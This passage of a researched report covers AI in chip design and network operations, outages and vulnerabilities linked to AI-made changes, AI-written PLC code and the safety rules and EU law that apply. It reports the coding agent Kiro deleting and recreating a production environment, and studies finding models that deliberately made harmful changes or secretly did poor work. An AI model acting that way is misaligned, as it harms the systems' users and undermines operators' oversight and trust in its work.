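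Redwood suggests that AI can turn a specification into working logic with little help. Jalapeño shows that a company can use AI heavily and still get a working chip back from the factory, with a lot of help from engineers and Broadcom. AlphaChip has also contributed to finished chips, but only to their layout.

### Agents from the EDA companies

Unlike OpenAI, most chip companies can't build their own models, so they are more likely to buy agents from the three firms that dominate EDA software. These agents are Cadence's ChipStack, Synopsys's AgentEngineer and Siemens's Fuse. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) describes how all three use the propose-and-check loop, with conventional EDA tools checking the model's proposals.

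Suppose the specification calls for a buffer that stores up to 16 messages and must never lose one. The agent writes the RTL and a testbench, then runs them in a simulator. One test fails because the buffer accepts a 17th message and overwrites the first. The agent reads the log, corrects the condition for a full buffer and reruns the test. It can then use a formal tool to prove that the buffer never overwrites an unread message.

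But if the agent leaves out both the 17th message and the property about overwriting, the faulty buffer will pass the tools' checks. A manager should therefore ask who wrote the properties as well as which tool checked them.

The companies advertise large gains in speed:

| Company | Claim | What it measures | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40×, from five weeks to under a day | One loop of RTL validation | Not stated (used at Nvidia) |
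| Synopsys | Up to 50× | Time to validated RTL, against its own tools without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 2×, or up to 5× in select cases | Specification to verified RTL, against a team taking four to six months | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 25% to 40% | Debugging time in early evaluations | Synopsys, with AMD evaluating |
| Altera | About 10× "in some areas" | Verification effort | Altera, in Cadence's press release |
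| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL | Fujitsu, in Synopsys' press release |
| Empyrean | Four weeks to one | One layout task | The company's chairman |

Every figure comes from a company that sells the tool or from one of its customers, and several are best cases. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because a large speedup in one part of a project can produce a much smaller one overall. Siemens EDA says checking takes up roughly half of a chip project. If an agent made all of that work 40 times faster and changed nothing else, the formula for kernels gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.0125), or about 1.95. That would roughly halve the schedule, which is close to Synopsys' more modest claim for the whole path from specification to verified RTL.

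Gains are harder to find in the physical design. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that a single tool run there can take days or weeks. An agent can make 288 attempts in a day if each takes a five-minute simulation, but only 15 in a month if each takes a two-day layout run. The results are also harder to judge than a test that passes or fails, because a layout may use less power but more area, and someone has to decide whether that is worth it. Partly for these reasons, language models probably contributed less to Jalapeño's physical design.

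Cadence and Synopsys grade their agents' autonomy from level 1 to level 5. Cadence defines level 5 as taking a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention", and said in June that it had reached it. Knoth later said this applied to only one domain, and put most of the company's agents at an advanced level 4. Synopsys also claims level 5 abilities for some agents, but insists that engineers must always be involved and make the crucial approvals. Each company wrote its own scale, and Siemens doesn't use numbers, so the levels are of little use for comparing products.

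### Autonomy levels in networks

Telecoms companies at least share a scale. TM Forum, an industry association, defines six levels of autonomy for running a network:

| Level | Name | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People do the work, with tools that help them monitor the network |
| 1 | Assisted | The system carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | The system handles some tasks from start to finish under certain conditions |
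| 3 | Conditional | The system notices changes and adjusts itself within parts of the network |
| 4 | High | The system predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Full | The system runs every service and every part of the network throughout its life |

A mobile mast may become overloaded during a football match. At level 1, an engineer notices the problem and runs a script that moves some phones to neighbouring masts. At level 3, the system detects the overload and moves the phones itself. At level 4, it could predict the overload from the fixture list and prepare the masts and the cables that connect them.

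A level describes how much of the work is automated, so a system that often makes bad decisions can still be at level 4. An operator can also reach level 4 for one task, such as saving energy at night, and remain at level 2 for most others. A claim to have a "level 4 network" therefore means little without a list of the tasks at that level and an error rate for each.

### AI systems in live networks

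The best-documented systems mostly help engineers find faults. NetAssistant, which ByteDance described in a 2024 paper, is a chatbot for people whose applications run in the company's data centres. Users ask about suspected network problems in ordinary language, and NetAssistant chooses and runs a series of diagnostic checks. ByteDance reported that the system had been in use for more than three years, handled hundreds of queries a day, and had reduced how many cases needed an engineer. It predates today's language models, so it is better evidence that such assistants are useful than of what current models can do.

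Alibaba's BiAn, described in 2025, helps engineers find the cause of network failures. It reads the monitoring data and ranks the devices most likely to be at fault, with an explanation for each. After ten months of use, Alibaba reported that BiAn had cut the time engineers took to find the cause of real incidents by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk ones. Finding the causes seems to be the hardest part of the job, since the models tested on Cornetto's broken networks often failed to find them all.

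BiAn and NetAssistant give advice and people make the repairs, so neither system needs a way to undo changes to the network. A wrong answer can still send an engineer to the wrong router during an outage, but the engineer may notice that the explanation doesn't fit.

Meta's engineers use a framework called Confucius to build AI applications for managing the company's network. Confucius breaks a request into steps and records which steps depend on others, so that, for example, it collects the current settings before it drafts new ones. It then calls Meta's existing management tools to carry out the steps. In 2025 Meta reported that Confucius had been running for two years and that more than 60 applications had been built on it.

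Those figures measure use, not how often the applications are right. It is more reassuring that Confucius connects to the validation methods Meta already had for critical operations. A proposed change that goes through them should face the same checks as one from an engineer.

Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an AI agent for Deutsche Telekom's radio access network (RAN), in early 2025. The RAN is the masts and equipment that connect phones to the rest of the network. The agent is meant to monitor it for signs of poor performance, rank the problems, and either recommend corrections or make them, which can include moving capacity and adjusting configurations. The companies built the agent on Google's Gemini 2.0, a model that is now several generations old.

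The announcement described expected benefits, not measured ones, and didn't include a procedure for reversing a bad change. It also didn't make clear how much the agents could do without approval. An agent that suggests a new setting for one mast and waits for approval carries little risk, but the same agent could spread a mistake before anyone noticed if it had permission to change hundreds of masts at once.

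Network engineers can already limit that risk on some routers by applying a change provisionally. If the engineer doesn't confirm the change within a set time, such as ten minutes, the router restores the old configuration. This works even when the change has cut off the engineer's access to the router, the problem that made the Rogers and Facebook outages so hard to repair. An agent could use the same mechanism, provided that a separate test of the network, rather than the agent's own judgement, triggers the confirmation.

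## Vulnerabilities and outages traced to AI-made changes

When a bad change causes an outage, engineers first try to find it and undo it. Determining whether AI made the change is often harder. In the Undo survey that Stokel-Walker reported, about four in five engineering leaders linked a recent incident to AI coding tools, but companies have published very few such incidents in enough detail for others to check.

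### How people trace a failure to AI

The most direct evidence of AI involvement is a signature in the code's history, such as a commit message that names an agent as a co-author. If that commit introduced the fault, an agent probably took part in the change, although the signature doesn't show who wrote which part. The signature can also disappear when developers combine commits. Khosravani and Mockus therefore recommend a standard label for AI involvement, similar to the sign-off line that some projects use to record a contributor's right to submit the code.

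If the code is private, outsiders have to rely on the company's account. Its engineers can read logs that nobody else sees, including the commands an agent ran, but the company decides what to publish and sometimes sells the tool under investigation. Leaked notes can show what staff thought before the company settled on a public explanation, though they may be early drafts that contain wrong guesses.

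Without direct evidence of AI's role, people infer it from circumstances, which are much weaker evidence. Microsoft 365 failed for more than a day in November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* asked whether AI-written code was responsible. It noted that AI was writing up to 30% of Microsoft's code in 2025, but acknowledged that nobody had found a link to the outage.

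Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in a special configuration of Windows. The defect made network gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. It came from a code change in July, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage*. It caused no noticeable trouble for over three months, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used different traffic and mostly older, less powerful servers. Then extra traffic from Teams reached the gateways while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

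Microsoft said the fault was unrelated to cyberattacks or AI agents, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*, but that doesn't establish who or what wrote the July code. People who talk about "AI outages" often don't distinguish between cases where AI wrote the faulty code or configuration, where an agent took a harmful action such as deleting a server, and where a person made the mistake while AI was in use. These cases need different remedies, because better tests can catch faulty code but won't stop an agent with too much access from deleting something.

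### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a single week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the phrase before the meeting to discuss the document. The newspaper saw both versions. Whoever removed the phrase could have been correcting a wrong guess or hiding an embarrassing finding, and the two versions alone aren't enough to tell which.

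Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. That claim goes too far, since the tool's bad advice contributed to the incident even if better safeguards might have limited the damage.

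According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March, partly because of the company's AI assistant, Q. This led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders because of a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process. NDTV doesn't name AI as a cause of the second loss.

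The Financial Times also reported a new rule that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that Amazon denied this. But the documents NDTV describes set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review an engineer's work and the engineer must use an internal documentation and approval tool. These accounts may all be accurate, because Amazon denied only a new approval rule specific to AI, and the two-person review applies to every change.

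Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data for an independent analysis. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many changes were made with and without AI and how many incidents followed each kind, and they would have to adjust for how risky the changes were.

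### Kiro and the cloud outage

A separate dispute concerns Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

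In its statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blames misconfigured access controls for the outage. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about it. Amazon also says that its AI tool, Kiro, asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

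The two explanations are compatible. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it tried to. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But how much access an agent should have depends on how often people and agents in that position would delete a working system, and neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has published those figures. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

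The newspaper also reported a second disruption. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that models had sometimes deliberately made harmful changes or secretly done poor work.

### Lovable's exposed databases

In the Lovable case, the fault was in the applications the AI system built. Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people create web applications by describing them in ordinary language. Many of these applications let the visitor's browser query a database directly. This is safe only if the database has rules, known as row-level security, that limit which rows each visitor may read or change.

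Suppose a tennis club uses such an application to store its members' addresses, and the database has no rule that limits each member to their own row. Anyone can then query the database directly and get the whole list. A test that logs in as one member and checks the page will still pass, because the page shows each member only their own address. Coding agents also did badly at access control on LSCBench, where a missing rule can be just as hard to notice.

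Matt Palmer, who worked at the rival company Replit, examined 1,645 Lovable applications with a colleague in 2025 and found inadequate database rules in 170 of them, or about 10%. The resulting catalogue entry, CVE-2025-48757, describes how attackers without an account could read or write data in sites built with Lovable. It also records Lovable's objection that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own applications' data. The contract may support that objection, but many customers use Lovable because they can't write code, so they are poorly placed to notice a missing database rule.

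The case also shows that a count of CVEs doesn't reflect how many applications or users a flaw affects. All 170 applications share one entry, and a single flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses would also get one.

### Network changes

No publicly documented outage seems to have been caused by a faulty network change that an AI model wrote or applied. The nearest cases involve conventional automation. In July 2026, a defect in the software that turns Microsoft's maintenance requests into automatic instructions disrupted the company's Azure cloud in the western United States. According to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage*, the software wrongly included extra devices in a routine maintenance job. The published explanation doesn't mention an AI model.

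Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, attributes a large AWS outage in October 2025 to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault was in the automated system that manages network names, and it erased the address that programs used to reach a major database service. Hall warns that blaming every outage on a language model draws attention away from faults like this.

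Failures that began with people's own changes, such as the Rogers and Facebook outages, are the natural baseline for those traced to AI-made changes. More recently, a faulty configuration disrupted Azure for about eight hours in October 2025. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, a software defect had let the configuration through, and Microsoft recovered by restoring the last one known to work.

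The lack of documented AI cases is only weak evidence that agents configure networks safely. The best-documented network assistants, such as Alibaba's BiAn, give advice and leave the changes to people, so there have been few chances for them to cause an outage directly. Operators may also have had small incidents they never published.

### Counting vulnerabilities that AI introduced

Public code allows a more systematic search. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. The tracker works backwards from the repair:

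1. It collects security advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the repaired code came from.
3. It searches those earlier commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools.
4. A language model studies the flaw and judges whether the AI-signed commit really introduced it.

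The second step is the least reliable. Suppose an agent writes a download page in March without a check on who is requesting the file. A person changes the page's indentation in May, and someone adds the missing check in July. Git blame can't trace a check that didn't exist, only the lines around it. It shows the May commit as the last to change those lines, so the flaw appears to be the person's. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites research showing that such tools are unreliable at finding the commit that introduced a vulnerability, and that using agents to trace bugs reduces the problem without solving it.

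Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker recorded 78 vulnerabilities with an AI signature, 43 of them critical or high in severity. These appear to be the latest figures, since Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, written after mid-July, gives the same total and end date. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

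These 78 cases are a minimum, because Vibe Security Radar had a fix to work from for only 24% (about 11,200) of the 46,831 advisories it scanned, and it can't detect AI tools that leave no signature. Dividing 78 by 11,200 or 46,831 therefore wouldn't give AI's share of vulnerabilities. When the count stood at 74, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the lab couldn't detect AI in the remaining cases, which didn't necessarily mean humans had written them.

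Zhao estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher, which would mean several hundred cases. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most of the traces were gone. The estimate is plausible but rough, since OpenClaw was built more heavily with AI than is typical of open-source software.

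A few projects and tools also heavily influence the count. Of the ten latest vulnerabilities on the tracker's front page, five were in OpenClaw and eight came from commits with Claude Code's signature. Claude Code may be more widely used than its competitors or leave its signature more consistently, so these figures don't show that it writes less secure code than they do.

### Agents that repair vulnerabilities

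AI signatures also appear on commits that fix vulnerabilities. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in the commits cited by 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. The first pass matched 498 advisories, but in 29 of these the only evidence was a human co-author named Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent. Of the remaining 469, 448 had a commit that credited an AI tool directly, and 21 had only a commit that added instructions or settings for an agent.

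The share of advisories with such traces rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September. Agents repaired serious flaws as well as minor ones, with 53.1% of the flaws rated high or critical in severity, close to the 50.3% for other advisories from the same months.

The types of flaw did differ. Flaws that let an attacker make a server contact an address it shouldn't accounted for 11.1% of these advisories, about twice the share among the others, while cross-site scripting was half as common. Segal and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the kinds of project that adopted agents early. The study looked at commits cited in connection with a repair, so its figures don't show which flaws agents create. Some of those commits may be tests or release changes rather than the fix itself, because the researchers didn't sort them by role.

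A careless search for AI signatures in commits linked to vulnerabilities could therefore count a repair as a cause. Comparing the 469 with Georgia Tech's 78 also doesn't show that AI fixes more flaws than it introduces. The Georgia Tech count ends six months earlier and requires tracing each flaw back to its origin, while fixes are easier to find because advisories usually cite the commits that helped make them.

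### The surge in recorded vulnerabilities

Both counts are tiny beside the total vulnerabilities recorded in 2026. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, mainly because people had begun using AI tools to find flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

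The timing of the rise in reported flaws supports AI-assisted discovery as the main cause. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes Epoch AI data on serious flaws reported by 21 organisations. The monthly number began climbing sharply in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and reached about 1,500 in June, over 3.5 times the previous record.

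AI isn't the whole explanation, though. Monthly CVE counts have been rising for years, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds that the growth had already sped up in October 2022. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing old backlogs, and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention.

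### Why a rising count doesn't mean worse code

The number of flaws that people report depends on how many exist and on how hard people look:

flaws reported = flaws present × share found and reported

Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. In the first year, researchers find 5% of them, or 50, and the company fixes them all. Its programmers also add 20 new ones, leaving 970. In the second year, AI tools find 20% of those, or 194. Reports nearly quadruple, even though the software started the second year with fewer flaws than the first.

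A CVE's date shows when it was published, not when the flaw was written. A bug that a person introduced in 2006 and an AI tool found in 2026 counts towards the 2026 total. To find out whether new code is getting worse, researchers would have to sort flaws by when they entered the code, divide by the amount of code written at the time, and search old and new code equally hard. Georgia Tech's tracing is a step towards this, but the tracker lacks figures for how much code AI and people each wrote.

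The surge doesn't show that new code is safe either. Laboratory tests still find many vulnerabilities in generated code, and some will be counted in later totals. According to VulnCheck, a security firm that Clubic cites, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but a constant share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws.

### Too many fixes at once

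Finding a flaw helps only once someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. GitHub reviewed 10,492 advisories published between January and late September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. Segal and colleagues found that GitHub reviewed advisories almost as soon as they appeared until about April, but fell further and further behind from May. Automatic alerts to users depend on this review. Advisories with traces of an AI agent waited in the same queue as the rest, and the difference in waiting time could be due to chance.

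Repairs are further behind. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% were marked as fixed.

In November 2026, several American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages within days of each other. Bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were responsible, according to three people cited in a Washington Sun report that Stanciuc (2026) relays in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave a similar explanation to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*. This evidence is second-hand, with no technical report to support it. If it is right, AI found the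 flaws and people made the damaging changes, though Forlini notes that it isn't clear what the AI tools had recommended.

The number of fixes alone could explain a rise in outages. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 repaired about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose a company installs every fix, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of breaking something. The chance that at least one fix breaks something is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰, or about 16%, for the smaller update and 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%, for the larger. The chance rises steeply even though each fix is as reliable as before, and it rises further if staff have less time to test each one.

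Waiting to install a fix isn't safe either, because attackers can exploit the flaw once it is published. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini he hopes reports will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. That will happen only if companies fix old flaws faster than their programmers and agents add new ones.

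## Rules and responsibility for machine-made work in critical infrastructure

AI-written code can end up in a power station or waterworks whose operator has never used a coding agent. The least visible route is through a shared open-source library. For example, an agent might change a library that reads time-stamped messages, and a volunteer might merge the change. A supplier might then build the library into its pump-monitoring software, and a water company might install that software without knowing the library exists. When a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging library, became public in December 2021, many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained the library.

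Supplier updates can spread errors quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. AI had no known part in that error, but an update written by an AI agent would spread just as quickly. Flaws in chips spread more slowly but last longer. The same microcontroller may be used in electricity meters, railway signals and mobile masts, and if software can't work around a flaw in its logic, the owners have to replace the devices.

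A plant's operator usually can't tell which parts of its software a model wrote, because any record of that stays in the supplier's repository. A safety rule that applied only to AI-written code would therefore be hard to enforce at the plant. Most existing rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### Controller code for industrial plant

AI-generated work reaches critical infrastructure most directly through code that runs the machinery. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that operates equipment such as pumps, conveyors and lifts. It repeats a cycle called a scan, often many times a second. In each scan it reads the sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs, which might open a valve or start a motor.

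In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write 301 small PLC programs. They ran each one beside a reference program with the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan. With one attempt per task, 85% of the programs compiled, but only 75% behaved correctly throughout. For the best model, GPT-5.5, 84% behaved correctly. Across all the models, the success rate fell from 87% when the reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% when it had more than 80.

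One task was a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit should pass its old value to the next while the first takes a new value. If the row holds 1111 and the new value is 0, the result should be 0111. GPT-4o's program updated the first bit first, so the 0 spread along the whole row in a single scan and gave 0000. A reset two scans later cleared the row in both this program and the correct one, so a test of only the final outputs would have missed the fault. Such a test would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs that the researchers studied closely. In a plant, a wrong output lasting one scan may have no effect, or it may trip a circuit breaker.

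Chen and colleagues took their reference programs from existing code and used a model to help write some of the requirements from those programs. Two PLC engineers reviewed the results, but any error they missed in a reference program would count as correct behaviour.

The other study, *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a simulated plant and gives the example of a gripper that has to pick up a part. The program closes the gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes a little slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the part. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding anything.

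Kim and colleagues set 100 tasks and ran each program under several conditions. Easy tasks involve one basic function, and hard ones involve separate jobs that share equipment, such as two requests for the same shuttle. The last two columns count the runs on hard tasks that broke a safety rule, for example by moving a device when an interlock should have prevented it:

| Model | Success, easy | Success, hard | Safety violations, motion control | Safety violations, material handling |
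|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 25% | 65% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% | 63% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% | 75% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% | 38% | 57% |

These error rates are for first drafts, because the models had no tools and couldn't see how the plant responded and try again. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. An agent with a good plant simulator would probably do better, much as agents on NetConfArena corrected mistakes after seeing the routers' replies. The simulator also has limits, because the researchers haven't compared it with measurements from real equipment.

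Kim and colleagues also tried their own adaptations of four published methods that generate and check PLC code. On the hard tasks, only one method did better than plain GPT-5.5, and only on material handling (31% compared with 29%). In one failure, the program had to hand a part to a receiving device. The model wrote code that kept the gripper closed until the receiver confirmed it had the part, and it wrote the same condition into the properties for the checker. The code passed its check, but in the simulated plant the gripper held on to the part and waited.

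### What safety standards require

Industries with dangerous equipment had rules for software long before AI could write it. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Engineers start with a hazard, such as excess pressure in a boiler, and decide how reliably the safety function (opening a relief valve, say) must work. This gives a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 3, a function that rarely has to act may fail on no more than about one demand in 1,000.

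That target covers random hardware failures. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, and engineers can't calculate the rate of mistakes from the wear on a part. The standard therefore lists methods for designing, reviewing, testing and analysing software, and recommends more demanding ones at higher levels. Assessors with some independence from the project then judge the evidence.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. Traceability is central to the standard. Each requirement for the aircraft leads to more detailed software requirements, then to code and tests, and the team records the links in both directions. The team must explain or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement,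 which is a good way to catch features that an AI agent added without being asked.

Level A also has a strict rule about testing decisions. Suppose a program shuts a valve when

(pressure high AND sensor valid) OR stop button pressed

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. The tests don't have to cover all eight, but they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

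| Pressure high | Sensor valid | Stop pressed | Valve should shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If an agent's program didn't check whether the sensor was valid, it would fail the third test by shutting the valve. The test works equally well on a person's code.

### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that accepting generated code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" under DO-178C or IEC 61508. This is right, but the reason given, that language models provide no formal guarantee of correctness, seems incomplete because human programmers provide none either. Unreviewed code can't be certified because the reviews, tests and traces are missing, and a team can supply those for code from any author. Wei and colleagues'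 system, FORGE, applies formal verification to generated Java to produce some of this evidence, which they describe as a step towards certification.

Traceability is harder to trust when a model also writes the links. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for PLC programs and name the requirements clause that each test checked. Software could confirm that a test named a clause, but it couldn't check whether the clause justified the expected output. An agent could fill a certification file with thousands of plausible links in an afternoon, and an assessor who samples a few of them may learn little about the rest.

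The independence requirement has a similar problem. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. A second copy of the same model might formally count as a different author, but it may well repeat the first copy's misinterpretation, as with the gripper that waited for a receipt.

DO-178C requires a team to qualify a tool (to show that it is trustworthy for its job) if the tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. An AI model needs no qualification if engineers check its code as thoroughly as they would check a colleague's. The team then writes less code by hand but still has to do all the checking, which is often most of the work.

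If the team wants to rely on the model's output without those checks in the most critical software, the rules require the tool's makers to develop it about as rigorously as the flight software, with requirements that trace into its code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular ones. Qualification also applies to a fixed version used in a defined way, but companies often update hosted models. IEC 61508 makes a comparable distinction between tools that can put errors into the running program, such as compilers, and tools that can only fail to reveal them, such as test programs.

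The most practical arrangement is the one in *Provably Safe AI*, which qualifies the small proof checker instead of the model. This suits PLC programs, many of which are short, but the verification tools are not mature enough. Dantas (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification*, assembled 50 programs from ten industries because the field had no standard set for comparing tools, and found that the tools disagree even on the meaning of a standard timer. A proof that a valve closes within five seconds may therefore not hold on a plant controller that implements the timer differently.

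The standards therefore carry over well when AI writes the code and badly when AI does the checking.

### European law on products

European law also puts the duty on whoever sells the product. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software "products with digital elements" on the EU market, and its duties are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. They extend from planning and design to maintenance, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, and an outside body may need to assess some of the products that matter most for security.

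The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This duty began on 11 September 2026, but most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. If a router maker learns at noon on Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a full notification by noon on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

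Infrastructure often contains very old equipment. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that, apart from the reporting duty, the Act's duties generally don't apply to products already on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty does cover these products, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them, but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. This comes partly from Commission guidance of July 2026, which isn't binding, although the authorities will probably look to it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

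The Cyber Resilience Act covers preventing and reporting flaws. Compensation for harm falls under the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

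A manufacturer can't escape liability by blaming the model that wrote the code. It may have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but not if it missed the defect only because it skipped the review.

The directive excludes free software developed outside commercial activity. If a volunteer merges an agent's faulty change and a company builds that library into a pump controller, the company is liable for the controller. Only individuals can claim under the directive. A resident made ill by contaminated water could do so, but a factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on its contracts or other law.

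### AI that runs the plant

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems in use. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

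If a waterworks uses a trained model to decide how much chlorine to add, and an error could make the dose dangerous, the model is probably a high-risk system under the AI Act. If a second waterworks uses an ordinary PLC program with fixed rules, written by Claude, the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the program because no AI operates in the plant, even though an error could be just as dangerous. The safety standards and product laws still cover the program.

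A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so the dates now are:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products under certain other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

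Official guidance for operators also concentrates on AI in use. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The guidance asks operators to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

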